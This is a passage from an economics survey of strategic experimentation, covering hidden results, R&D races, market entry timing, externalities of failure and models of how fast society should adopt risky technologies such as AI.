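*Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2016) shows that agents who hide their effort each use only the safe option until some date and only the risky one afterwards, rather than settling on a steady middling level of effort. In equilibrium, each agent picks its date at random, so the others can't predict it. If one agent were sure to switch to the risky option in March, another would do better to switch either earlier, since nobody would be learning anything before then, or later, to learn from the first.

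The agents then disagree about the option even though they have all seen the same public events. A quiet spell may mean that the option is good or that nobody else has started. In Example B, an agent who has used the option for five quiet years can cut its odds that the option is bad by 39%, while an agent who has not started has no such evidence.

These agents would be better off if they could see one another's effort, or if a mediator privately advised each of them when to start. In support of the model, Bonatti and Hörner point to large differences in how quickly US states took up hybrid corn, tractors, computers and beta-blockers. This evidence is weak because states also differ in their soils, farm sizes and hospitals, which could produce the same pattern.

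### Trying in order to look successful

In some models, agents can see each other's choices but not the results. In the exit games of the previous section, an agent who stopped could not return. In *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026) let two agents return to the risky option after leaving it. The agents take turns choosing, which matters because if they could switch at any instant, they could send each other coded messages by switching back and forth.

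An agent who has had a success will keep using the risky option at every turn. If an agent keeps trying, its neighbour therefore infers that it may have succeeded, and if it stops, that it has not. This gives an unsuccessful agent a reason to try once more, because doing so may encourage the neighbour to try again too and produce a result both can learn from.

For example, suppose a trial costs 1 and a good option succeeds half the time, with each success paying 4. Payoffs lose half their value from one round to the next, so these agents are very impatient. A lone agent would stop once its belief that the option is good fell below 0.40. At a belief of 0.39, a trial loses 0.22 today on average, and the chance of discovering a good option is worth only 0.195. But if the trial would also lead the neighbour to make one, the agent gains another 0.049, which makes the trial worthwhile. Such a trial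 breaks even at a belief of 0.381, which Renault and colleagues call the encouragement cut-off.

The neighbour knows about this temptation and allows for it. If an agent would go on trying whether or not it had succeeded, the neighbour would learn nothing from seeing it try. Two unsuccessful agents therefore can't keep encouraging each other for ever, because each would eventually learn only from its own failures and stop. Renault and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium, if the option is bad, the agents always stop eventually, but only after at least as many trials as they would have made with public results.

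Is the extra experimentation a good thing? In the example it depends on where the agents start.

- **From a belief of 0.50**, a united pair would make two trials before giving up. With public results, self-interested agents make only one, because a failure takes their shared belief to 0.33. With private results, the second agent doesn't know that the first has failed, so it tries too. The first agent is then too pessimistic to bluff and stops. They make two trials, as a united pair would.
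- **From a belief of 0.46**, a united pair would stop after one failure. With private results the second agent still makes its trial, so the pair makes twice as many as it should.

Renault and colleagues prove that no pure equilibrium between two agents, meaning one in which nobody randomises, is worse than this. If the option is bad, the number of trials ranges from two fewer than a united pair would make (the joint optimum) to twice as many. An earlier version of the paper, from December 2025, put the minimum at the joint optimum. With more agents, the upper limit is the joint optimum multiplied by the number of agents, as if each agent repeated the whole group's work.

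These limits hold under two conditions. First, the agents must interpret each other reasonably, so that when one stops, the other concludes that the first agent's past trials failed. Second, the equilibrium must be pure, meaning that the agents don't randomise. Patient agents often have no reasonable pure equilibrium unless a good option succeeds almost every time. In one case from Renault and colleagues, the agents randomise and end up making one, two or three trials when two would be best. So hiding results doesn't guarantee that a group will make enough trials.

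In a footnote to their 2016 survey, Hörner and Skrzypacz wrote that they knew of no model in which strategic interaction led to too much experimentation. Renault and colleagues say that the 2015 paper by Heidhues, Rady and Strack already contained such equilibria, but that these relied on one agent taking another's pause as a sign of success. The newer result does not depend on this odd belief. Knowing that agents can learn from one another is therefore no longer enough to assume that they will experiment too little.

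### Messages that cost nothing

In a 2012 working paper by Heidhues and colleagues, two agents see each other's choices but not the results. Before each round, they can send each other messages that are free to send and impossible to check.

Agents in this setting have no reason to lie about their results. An agent who has had a success knows that the risky option is good and has nothing left to learn, so it doesn't mind what its neighbour does and may as well report the success. An agent who has not had one gains nothing by claiming a success, because the neighbour would believe the claim and use the risky option from then on, and its choices would no longer reveal anything about its own results. Agents can therefore do anything with private results that they could do with public ones.

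Agents can also do better by withholding their results for a while. Suppose two agents in Example A start with a 75% chance that the option is good, and agree to try it at full effort for eleven years before reporting their results. If neither succeeds, each agent's own failures lower its belief to $1/2$ by the end of that time. Until then, the risky option pays at least as much as the safe one even in the short run. When they report, their combined failures lower the belief to $1/4$, where a pair acting together would stop. If they had shared their results all along, they would have reached $1/2$ after five and a half years, and soon afterwards each would have begun to leave the work to the other.

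An agent that breaks the agreement by resting gives up a payoff that looks attractive to it at the time. It also ends the silence and so loses the prospect of full effort from its neighbour.

This arrangement achieves the joint optimum only if the agents start out optimistic enough. In Example A, with short gaps between decisions, a starting belief of $3/4$ is enough for two agents. For four agents, 0.63 is enough, because a larger group collects the same number of results in less time, so each member sees fewer of its own failures before reporting. Agents who start somewhat less optimistic can still do better than they would with public results, though they may fall short of the joint optimum.

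Heidhues and colleagues describe another arrangement, which works from any belief above the joint cut-off if the gaps between decisions are short enough. If North rests when it should be trying, South concludes that North has already had a success and grown careless. South then uses the risky option for ever, so North can learn nothing from watching South. The threat deters resting, but South's conclusion is hard to accept, because an agent who knew that the option was good would lose money by resting. Renault and colleagues rule out such beliefs. The agreement to report later is more credible, and its condition is the one to check in practice.

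Both arrangements also assume that a successful agent doesn't care whether its neighbours succeed. Without that, nothing ensures that it will tell the truth.

### Dead ends that rivals keep to themselves

*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) models two competing firms and two lines of research, one of them risky because it may turn out to be a dead end. A firm that discovers the dead end can switch to the other line, and it keeps the discovery secret because it gains if its competitor keeps working on the risky one.

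A small example shows how much hiding a dead end can delay innovation. Suppose two firms are competing and the first to innovate takes the whole prize. A firm working on the safer line needs four years on average to succeed. A firm working on the risky line needs four years on average either to succeed or, if the line is a dead end, to discover that. One firm has just discovered that the risky line is a dead end. If it tells its rival, both work on the safer line, each has an even chance of winning, and the innovation arrives in two years on average. If it keeps quiet, its chance of winning rises to 75%, and the innovation takes three years on average.

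The extra year comes from what Akcigit and Liu call dead-end replication, in which one firm spends time and money on a line that the other already knows is a dead end. The other inefficiency in their model is that firms abandon the risky line too early. In the example, suppose the risky line was equally likely to be good or a dead end when both firms started on it. Two years later, neither firm has announced an innovation, and one of them has found neither an innovation nor a dead end. If firms always disclosed dead ends, that firm would still think the chances were even. Since they don't, its rival may have found a dead end and left, so the chance that the line is a dead end is 60%. The firm may then give up on a line that would have worked.

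Hiding failures can make a group spend too much time on bad options and too little on good ones. Counting trials would not reveal the problem, because the two errors can cancel out in the total.

The 2013 working paper also considers a central body that gives firms an incentive to report promptly what they are working on and what they have found. In the example, a firm would need at least a quarter of the prize to make up for the lower chance of winning after it shares its news. Its rival gains that much from the news, and both gain from getting the prize earlier, but trust is an obstacle to a private deal. A firm that thought the risky line was promising would want its rival to believe it was a dead end. A central body that can also see what each firm is working on has some protection against this, since it would notice if a firm reported a dead end and kept working on it.

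### When admitting a failure pays

Agents can have a reason to hide a failure even when they aren't rivals, as in Example A. There, an agent whose trial has failed would prefer its neighbour not to know, because the news would make the neighbour more pessimistic, and it would then run fewer trials for the agent to learn from.

Even a small cost can keep agents silent. In Marlats and Ménager (2011), *Strategic communication in exponential bandit problems*, two agents face the problem of Example A but must pay to communicate. When each can pay to show the other its results, neither does so in any equilibrium. As with the encouragement effect in Example A, only a success could prompt a useful response, and an agent that has succeeded no longer needs one.

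Exchange works better because agents can share their failures as well as their successes, provided that each sees the other's results only when both have paid and the price isn't too high. They do this when their beliefs are intermediate, since another result is then most likely to change what they do. Each agent reveals its failures in order to see the other's. But total experimentation rises with the cost of communicating, because agents who share less have less opportunity to free-ride. Marlats and Ménager find that learning is fastest at a cost between zero and the level at which nobody communicates.

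An agent has less reason to hide a conclusive failure than an inconclusive one. In Example B, an agent whose machine has broken down will return to the safe option whatever the others do, so if they are not its competitors, it loses nothing by warning them. After an inconclusive failure, it may still want the others to keep testing, and reporting the failure could discourage them.

The incentive to disclose also depends on how the others would respond to the news. If the two firms in the example had agreed to share the prize, the one that found the dead end would want to tell the other immediately, because they would then get the prize a year sooner on average. But if the partners had no other line of research to turn to, and a failed trial still left some hope, a partner who heard about the failure would only work less. The one who had failed would then have a reason to keep quiet, even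 though both wanted the project to succeed.

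## When one agent's success costs the others

In Example A, one agent's discovery was worth as much to its neighbours as to itself, so each was content to let the others look for it. Firms in a patent race don't have this reason to wait, because the first to make the discovery takes the prize and its success is worth nothing to the others. However, firms still learn from a rival's failures.

### A race for a single prize

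Suppose two firms are working on an invention that may be impossible. The first to succeed gets \$5 million and the other gets nothing. Work costs each firm \$1 million a year, and if the invention is possible, a firm needs a year of work on average to succeed. Both firms see a success as soon as it happens, and neither discounts the future.

Write $w$ for the prize and $c$ for the yearly cost of work. At belief $p$, work brings in an average of $p\lambda w$ a year, so a firm should continue as long as this covers the cost. It stops at

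$$p = \frac{c}{\lambda w},$$

which is $1/5$ here. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017), in *Contests for Experimentation*, derive this rule for a race with any number of firms. It is simpler than the earlier rules because a firm gains nothing by resting while its rival works. If the rival succeeds, the prize is gone, and if it fails, the firm is left with a less promising project than the one it could have been working on.

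From even odds, the belief reaches $1/5$ after 1.39 firm-years without a success, or about eight months of work by both firms. If the invention is possible, they miss it a quarter of the time. Ten firms would do the same total work in seven weeks and miss it just as often.

Winner-take-all competition doesn't by itself lead to too much research, but it can lead to too little. In Example A, a larger group should have persisted for longer because every member could use a discovery. Here there is only one invention to be made, however many firms are looking for it. If its full value to society is \$5 million, a united group would also stop at $1/5$, so the race produces the right amount of work. If it is worth \$10 million, work should continue until the belief falls to $1/10$, so the race ends too soon.

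Firms in a real race can also vary how hard they work. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, find that firms cut their research as they grow more pessimistic, and may drop out. At any given level of pessimism, more rivals tend to make each firm work harder. But more rivals also produce failures faster, which makes firms pessimistic sooner, so later in the race a firm with many rivals may be working harder or less hard than one with few.

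*Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) describes two opposite effects of a rival's partial success. The rival is now ahead, but it has also shown that the project may be easier than it looked. Suppose two firms are racing to complete an invention with two stages, each taking an average of a year if the invention is possible. One firm thinks there is a 30% chance that it is, so if both keep going, this firm has a 15% chance of winning. Its rival then completes the first stage, which proves that the invention is possible. The firm must now finish two stages before its rival finishes one, but its chance of winning has risen to 25%. Had it started with a belief above $1/2$, the rival's progress would have lowered its chance of winning.

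### Hiding results and sharing the prize

Suppose an organiser has \$5 million to spend and wants the invention made. Halac and colleagues find that sharing the prize and hiding results together can work better than a public, winner-take-all contest. Neither change helps alone, because sharing the prize makes success worth less, and hiding results makes contestants worry that somebody has already won. The table gives the chance of missing a possible invention in the two-firm example.

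| | Results public | Results hidden until the end |
|---|---|---|
| First to succeed takes everything | 25% | 31% |
| All who succeed share equally | 25% at best | 16% |

Suppose a firm has worked for eight months without success in a contest with hidden results and a shared prize. Its own failures have lowered its belief to $1/3$, but it doesn't know whether its rival has succeeded.

- With probability $5/6$, the rival has failed too. The true odds are then as poor as in the public race, and further work brings in \$1 million a year on average, which only just covers the cost.
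- With probability $1/6$, the rival has succeeded. The invention is then certainly possible, and further work brings in half the prize, or \$2.5 million a year.

The average is \$1.25 million a year, so the firm keeps working. Both firms go on for eleven months instead of eight. The organiser needs only one success, so it benefits when the rival has failed and the firm keeps working only because it doesn't know that.

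If the winner took everything, a firm would gain nothing by succeeding after its rival, so hiding results would only discourage it. If results were public and the prize shared, each firm would be tempted to wait for the other to find out whether the invention was possible, and then work for its half of the prize. With a distant deadline, the chance of missing an invention that was possible would be at least 67%.

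With two contestants, the hidden, shared contest is better whenever half the prize would cover the cost of working on an invention known to be possible, which in the example requires a prize of more than \$2 million. Extra contestants can help, unlike in the public race. Five contestants miss a possible invention only 12% of the time. With more than five, the organiser should announce when five have succeeded, because a sixth of the prize would not justify further work.

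Halac and colleagues plot a case in which the invention initially has a 95% chance of being possible. In a public race, contestants find it 93.2% of the time, however many compete. A hidden contest works best with three contestants, who find it 94.8% of the time, and it succeeds more often than the public race with any number of contestants from two to thirteen.

In the two-firm example, a firm that succeeds has no reason to spoil the arrangement by telling its rival, because the news would convince the rival that the invention was possible and keep it working for a half share.

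The drawback is that a firm may work for months on something its rival has already invented. In the example, the two firms together spend about \$450,000 more on average than in the public race, and the chance that the invention gets made rises from 37.5% to 42%. The extra spending is worthwhile only if the invention is worth at least about \$10 million, twice the prize.

### Duplicated work and discouraged rivals

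Firms racing to innovate often use different methods. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) models two firms that can each pursue a breakthrough by an established method, which will work eventually, or a new one, which may be faster or may never work. The first success ends the race, and the strength of patent protection determines how the firms divide the prize.

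Equally able firms make the same choices they would make jointly, whatever the division. Rivalry makes a success by either method more valuable, so it doesn't favour one method over the other.

The result changes if one firm is better at using the new method. Suppose the established method takes either firm ten years on average. If the new method is good, it takes the stronger firm two and a half years and the weaker one five. The discount rate is 1 per decade, as in Example A. The stronger firm gives up on the new method when the belief that it is good falls to $1/4$. For the weaker firm, the two methods are equally fast at a belief of $1/2$, but the belief at which it switches in the model depends on how the prize is divided.

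| Winner's share of the prize | Belief at which the weaker firm gives up on the new method |
|---|---|
| One half, or the firms act jointly | 0.72 |
| Two thirds | 0.50 |
| All of it | 0.44 |

Each failure by the weaker firm brings the stronger one closer to giving up on the new method. When the firms share the prize equally, this hurts both, so the weaker firm leaves the new method early to the firm that is better at it. When the winner takes everything, the weaker firm wants its rival to give up, so it keeps using the new method even after the established one would be faster for it. In Example A, by contrast, an agent would have preferred its neighbours not to hear of its failures.

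Duplicated work and discouragement therefore have opposite effects. Rivalry makes the weaker firm test the new method for too long, and its failures lead the stronger firm to abandon the method sooner. On average, the breakthrough comes soonest when patents are just strong enough to give the winner two thirds.

Without rivalry, the weaker agent instead stops too early. In one example from Das and colleagues, two oil companies search separate patches, and one finds oil at 90% of the other's rate. If they acted jointly, the weaker company would drill until the belief fell to 0.41, but acting for itself, it stops at 0.49 and watches its neighbour. The stronger company also stops too early, at 0.35 instead of 0.29. Swapping roles more often no longer clearly helps, because each swap replaces some of the stronger company's drilling with slower drilling by its neighbour. Das and colleagues predict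 that small local companies in developing countries will often wait for a multinational to strike oil before they enter.

Das and Klein suggest that duplication may help explain why drug research became less productive between 1990 and 2010, while an international agreement was strengthening patents. The evidence supports this only loosely, because the agreement covered only inventions from 1995 onwards and much else changed in the industry over those twenty years.

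### Rushing in or holding back

Some projects are one-off investments, such as entering a new market, whose results everyone can see. The first firm to enter may gain a lasting advantage, but the second can find out whether the market is profitable before it invests. Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2003) compare the advantages of going first and second in *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare*.

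Suppose entry costs 6. In a good market the leader earns 18 and the follower 9, and in a bad one neither earns anything. The leader's entry reveals at once which kind of market it is. At belief $p$ the leader expects $18p - 6$. The follower enters only a good market, so it expects $3p$. Leading is better if

$$p \times 9 > (1-p) \times 6.$$

The left side is the chance of a good market times the extra amount the leader earns there. The right side is the chance of a bad market times the money the follower saves by staying out. The two sides are equal at $p = 0.4$.

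At a belief of 0.35, the leader expects a payoff of 0.3 and the follower 1.05. Each firm would rather enter than see the market stay empty, but would much rather the other went first. This war of attrition delays the first investment. At a belief of 0.45, the leader expects 2.1 and the follower 1.35, so each firm tries to enter before the other. This pre-emption brings the first investment forward, and a firm invests without the further market research it might have waited for if it had no rival.

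A favourable report can turn a standoff between two firms into a rush, for example by raising their belief that the market is good from 0.35 to 0.45. Above 0.46, the second firm won't wait to see how the first does, because the chance of earning 16 each in a good market if both enter together is worth more than the information it would gain by waiting.

Better public information can therefore do harm. In simulations by Thijssen and colleagues, two competing firms produce higher welfare than a monopolist when market research is scarce or unreliable, but lower welfare when it is plentiful and reliable. A monopolist would use good research to avoid bad markets, while competitors enter before they have it, sometimes both at once. Bloch, Fabrizi and Lippert also find that two firms learning about the cost of a project invest too early. The firms could agree that only one will enter, but that firm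 would have to pay the other a large part of the gains to stay out.

*Investment timing and learning externalities* (Décamps and Mariotti, 2004) shows how waiting becomes the main problem. Two firms can learn about a project from background news, which arrives only if the project is bad, and from the experience of whichever invests first. As in Example B, they grow more confident while no news arrives. But neither knows the other's costs, so each may wait in the hope that its rival has lower costs and will soon invest. *Learning and payoff externalities in an investment game* (Margaria, 2020) finds that firms wait for each other in a similar way when each has private evidence and does better by investing second.

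*Impact of Bayesian Learning and Externalities on Strategic Investment* reports that faster learning from the first investor's results can bring the first investment forward. This is an exception to the expected pattern, in which everyone waits longer when a follower can learn more.

### Which force is stronger?

To predict whether a group will try too much or too little, an analyst can start with $\phi$, the share of the value of one agent's success that reaches each of the others. This share is 1 in Example A, 0 in the winner-take-all race, and negative if a discovery destroys the others' existing business. When one of $N$ agents makes a last trial, a success is worth $1+(N-1)\phi$ times as much to the group as to that agent. The agent therefore tries too little if $\phi$ is positive and too much if it is negative.

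The table applies this to two agents with the payoffs of Example A, starting from even odds.

| Share that reaches the other agent | Belief at which the pair should stop | Agent-years of trying that are best for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 11.0 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 6.9 |
| $-1/2$ | 0.40 | 4.1 |

As before, self-interested agents won't all stop for good above $1/3$ in any of these cases. When a discovery makes the other agent lose half of what the finder gains, they therefore make at least 6.9 agent-years of trials, even though 4.1 would be best for them.

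Besanko and Wu (2013) use a model of this kind to compare competing firms with firms that do their research jointly. If a discovery benefits the firms that didn't make it, competition produces no more research or welfare than cooperation. If it harms them, competing firms experiment more than is best for the industry, as Das and Klein note. Cooperation then produces the same amount of research or less, but it may also lower welfare, because customers gain from a discovery that the industry as a whole would rather postpone, and a research joint venture has no reason to consider their gain.

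Hörner and colleagues show that when the overall effect on others is positive, competing firms that used threats could work at full speed down to the same stopping point. That would make competition look somewhat better, though they think Besanko and Wu's main insights would still hold. Hörner and Skrzypacz remarked that they knew of no model with too much experimentation, and this remark is therefore most reliable for agents who affect one another only through information.

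Firms can rush even when $\phi$ is positive, so timing needs a separate check. In the market-entry example, a good market is worth 12 to the leader after costs and 3 to the follower, so $\phi$ is $1/4$. At a belief of 0.45 the firms still rush, because entering first pays more than learning from the leader and entering second. An analyst can estimate both sides of this comparison from similar earlier markets, using how much more the first entrants earned than followers in the good ones and how much they lost in the bad ones.

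The rewards for being first or second depend on more than technology. Patents raise the reward for being first, while cheap imitation raises the reward for being second. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, find that the cost of imitation helps determine whether firms race or wait, and that the industry earns most when they do neither.

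The timing of entry is another clue. If a second firm enters only after the first has shown good results, there was probably still something to gain from being second. If several firms enter within weeks of one another, before any has results, they were more likely trying not to be late. But a favourable public report could also bring in several firms that don't compete with one another, so the clue is useful only when the analyst knows that one firm's entry would reduce what the others could earn.

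## When a failure harms others

In Example B, a breakdown costs only the agent whose machine fails. Two changes to the example show how much it matters when a breakdown harms others. Neither comes from a published paper. Each alters only one cost in Keller and Rady's equations.

### When outsiders bear part of the damage

Suppose a breakdown still costs 2 in all, but the agent whose machine fails pays only a share $f$ of it. The rest falls on outsiders, who gain nothing if the machine works. If everyone's losses count, two agents should start at $q = 0.75$, as before. But they will act as if a breakdown cost only $2f$.

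If they behave alike, they use the risky machine fully once $q$ has fallen to $3/(4f+1)$. At worse odds each expects a cost of

$$W(q) = 2f-(1-q)\left[2f+1+\ln\frac{(4f-2)\,q}{3(1-q)}\right],$$

and they start where this equals 1, the cost of the safe machine.

| Share of the damage the agents bear | Two self-interested agents start at | They reach full effort at | A united pair that ignores outsiders starts at |
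|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.716 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| 92% | 0.750 | 0.641 | 0.781 |
| 75% | 0.834 | 0.750 | 0.857 |
| Under 50% | any $q$ | any $q$ | any $q$ |

Two agents who bear all the damage from a failure start too late, because each would rather the other took the risk. They start sooner if outsiders bear some of the damage, and the two errors cancel when the agents bear about 92% of it. Larger groups free-ride more, so outsiders must bear a larger share to offset the delay. Four agents start at the right point, 0.833, when they bear about 78%. A lone agent has nobody to wait for, so any damage to outsiders makes it start too early.

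Even at 92%, the agents start using the machine at the right point but use it too little. At $q = 0.70$, each commits 32% of its resources, when both should use the machine fully. At 75%, they use it fully whenever they should, but they also use it somewhat when $q$ is between 0.75 and 0.834, where they shouldn't use it at all.

Cooperation between the agents, which helped in Example B, can now do harm. If two agents who bear 75% of the damage cooperate, they start at 0.857 instead of 0.834. At $q = 0.80$ each expects to pay 0.933, which is less than the safe machine costs, but the expected loss to outsiders is another 0.133 per agent. The total is 1.067 per agent, so the pair should have stayed with the safe machine.

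If agents bear less than 50% of the cost of a breakdown, even a machine known to be bad costs its user less than the safe one. The agents therefore keep using it after a breakdown proves that it is bad. If they bear 40%, each saves 0.2 per decade by doing so, and outsiders lose 1.2. Better information would not help, since the agents already know that the machine is bad.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies that deploy AI systems and may suffer a security breach. It finds that when part of the damage from a breach falls outside the company, the company deploys at least as much AI as would be best for society.

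### When one failure ends the game for everyone

In the second change, the first breakdown anywhere is a disaster that ends the game and costs every agent the equivalent of paying $D$ per decade for ever. Breakdowns have no other costs. With $D = 100$, each agent's loss is a hundred times the cost of using the safe machine for ever.

If all $N$ agents go ahead, each expects to pay $qNLD/(r+NL)$, with the same discounting as for the first breakdown in Example B. The group should go ahead if this is less than $s$, which means up to

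$$q = \frac{(r+NL)\,s}{NLD}.$$

Now consider one agent when all the others are going ahead. Using its own machine saves it $s$. If the machines are bad, running one more of them may bring the disaster forward. The others would have caused it eventually, so the present value of the loss to each agent is $D/(r+NL)$. The agent therefore goes ahead if $s$ exceeds $LqD/(r+NL)$, or up to

$$q = \frac{(r+NL)\,s}{LD}.$$

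This is $N$ times the joint cut-off, because the agent gets the whole saving from its own machine but counts only its own share of a loss that falls on all $N$ agents.

| Agents | Highest $q$ at which the group should go ahead | Highest $q$ at which all going ahead is an equilibrium | Each agent's expected cost at that second point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 3% | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 5% | 4 |
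| 30 | 1.03% | 31% | 30 |

Four agents may all go ahead at 5%, even though each then expects a cost four times that of the safe machine. A larger group should be slightly more cautious here, but its members may be far too bold. In Example B, by contrast, a larger group should have been bolder, and self-interested agents were too timid.

When $q$ is between 1.25% and 5%, it is also an equilibrium for all four agents to stay with the safe machine. At 2%, an agent that went ahead alone would save 1 per decade and take on an expected loss of about 2. Surviving would not lead to later gains either, because the others would join in once $q$ fell to 1.25%, and the agent would then be no better off than with the safe machine. So each agent's choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

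*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same pattern in a richer model. Two firms each choose how fast to develop a technology, and if it gets ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold, a disaster may end both firms' profits. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint from a tied position is not. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, and at high risk racing no longer is. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is permanent, and when the risk is high enough, a firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds the $N$-fold gap among competing AI laboratories, each of which counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds.

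In this version of Example B, the agents gain nothing by learning from failure. In the original, they could go back to the safe machine after a breakdown, which is why it could be worth trying a machine that was probably bad. Here, nobody is left to go back after a disaster. Quiet years still make the agents more hopeful, but they would have carried on anyway, so no result changes what they do. Patience therefore makes the group more cautious, whereas in the original it made the group more willing to experiment. A very patient group should try almost any machine in the original, but here it should accept a risk of only $s/D$, or 1%.

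Learning without running the machine becomes very valuable. At $q = 5\%$, a free and conclusive laboratory test would cut each agent's expected cost from 1 to 0.05.

Physicists faced a choice of this kind before they switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York state, because some people feared its collisions could destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that more theoretical work, perhaps with some cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have greatly lowered the upper limit on that risk.

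Theories of machine learning have mostly ignored such cases. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), nearly all assume that a learner can recover from any error, which makes it reasonable to try everything. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, instead lets the learner choose to do nothing, and allows it to experiment only where it can be sure a mistake would not be catastrophic.

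### Learning by waiting or by using

Most harms are worse than an ordinary breakdown but less severe than total catastrophe. Economists who study how fast society should adopt a risky technology usually assume that people survive the first disaster but can't fully undo what they have already adopted.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. With probability $q$, the new technology is subject to a disaster that would arrive at rate $L$ and do damage in every sector using it. Each of those sectors would then have a chance $\eta$ of being unable to switch back. As long as no disaster occurs, $q$ falls at the rate $Lq(1-q)$. This rate doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology, so society learns just as fast if none have. The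 equation is the same as in Example B with one machine always running.

A sector should adopt when its gain today exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck:

$$Y_N - Y_O > q L \eta\left[\frac{Y_O}{r-g_O}+\frac{Z-Y_N}{r-g_N}\right].$$

$Y_N$ and $Y_O$ are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, $g_N$ and $g_O$ are their growth rates, and $Z$ is the yearly damage after a disaster, which grows with $Y_N$. The sectors that would do the least damage should adopt the new technology first.

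In their numerical example, $q$ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. Under their formula, no sector adopts for about 18 years, half have adopted by year 35 and all by year 43. Part of the initial delay would occur even without any danger, because the two technologies start out equally good and there is little to gain at first by switching.

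If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A faster-growing technology would do more damage if a disaster occurred. A short delay also sacrifices less, since most of the technology's benefits lie far in the future. This result assumes that damage grows in proportion to the technology's power, which seems reasonable for deliberate misuse but less so for harms such as the loss of a fixed number of jobs.

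Private firms adopt too early in this model because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. In an example where firms in the most harmful sector count about 45% of the damage, every sector adopts by about year 31 instead of year 43. Sectors can also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for social media companies. Firms in the model never wait for one another because they learn nothing from each other's adoption, so there is no free-rider effect to offset their early adoption, as there is in the first change to Example B.

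Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes the assumption about learning, arguing that many harms show up only when people use a technology. His model has two periods and a single planner. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit $b$ per period, and does damage $d$, larger than $b$, if the technology is harmful. If the planner adopts a fraction $x$ in the first period, any harm is discovered with probability $x$.

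Take $b = 1$ and $d = 2$, which give the same gains and losses as Example B, and suppose the planner values the second period at $\delta = 0.9$ of the first. Without any learning, it would adopt if $q$ were below 0.5. If it can reverse adoption, it should adopt fully in the first period up to

$$q = \frac{(1+\delta)\,b}{d+\delta b} \approx 0.66,$$

because wide use will reveal any harm in time to stop. Going slowly would only delay the news.

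If adoption is permanent, the planner faces a conflict, since wider use reveals more but leaves less room to act on it. When it adopts only part of the way at first, the best fraction is

$$x = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{b-qd}{2\delta q(d-b)}.$$

An optimistic planner with $q = 0.4$ should adopt 78% at first, where without learning it would have adopted fully. A pessimistic one with $q = 0.52$ should adopt 46%, where it would have adopted nothing. Above about 0.55 it should not adopt at all. (The January 2024 manuscript prints some of these results differently, but its own payoff formulas give these.)

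Gans also analyzes a version of his model in which learning comes with time alone, which he calls lab learning. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes adoption in the first period.

| | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Learning requires use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for pessimists |
| Learning comes with time | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

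In both models, an optimistic planner should hold back when adoption is permanent. The models differ most when a planner can reverse adoption or starts out pessimistic, because then Gans's kind of learning favours trying the technology sooner.

Which assumption fits depends on the harm. A laboratory can test whether a chemical is toxic, but it is much less able to show how a new social media algorithm, one of Gans's examples, will change people's behaviour once millions are using it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption mainly as a simplification, though they add that people may recognise many misuses before a technology is fully in use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They point out that the two can depend on each other, since some side effects appear only after a technology has been widely used for long enough.

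In arguing for speed, Gans also assumes that society can still respond after the first sign of harm. If that first sign were the disaster described above, wider use would bring it closer without teaching anyone anything useful. He is mostly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, from which recovery is at least possible. His model also leaves out the waiting game, because it has a single planner. If only use reveals harm, separate firms have the same reason as the agents in Example B to let someone else go first.

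A second model, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), adds a choice between two technologies, either of which may harm outsiders. People learn about each technology only by using it. If every sector uses the first and no harm appears, they can be sure that it is safe, but they have learned nothing about the second. Gans finds that it can be better to put more research into the leading technology, so that it becomes worth using even if it turns out to be harmful, than to split research between the two so that a fallback is ready.

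### Who looks for the harm

In these adoption models, knowledge of harm arrives by itself or as a by-product of use. In *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026), a firm or a regulator has to look for it. The firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating whether the product is harmful, so investigating lowers its chance of success. Anything it finds becomes public. The regulator can investigate only once the product is on the market. It can fine the firm or ban the product if it has proof of harm. It may or may not be able to ban the product without proof.

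Ideally, whichever side can investigate more cheaply would do most of the investigating. But if the rules lead the regulator to make the right decisions, the firm won't investigate at all. When expected harm is moderate, the regulator should allow a product whose harm is unknown, so evidence could only bring the firm a fine. When expected harm is large, the regulator should ban such a product, and the firm might investigate to escape the ban. In this case, however, the regulator investigates enough itself only if fines take the firm's entire profit, which leaves the firm with nothing to gain from the evidence.

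The rules can encourage a firm to investigate only by making the regulator's decisions worse. In one set of examples, the product is worth 2 to society before any harm is subtracted. When expected harm is 1.49 or less, it is better to let the regulator decide well, even though the firm then won't investigate. When expected harm is 1.65 or more, it is better to let the regulator ban products without proof and to keep fines below the firm's profit, so that the firm has a reason to investigate.

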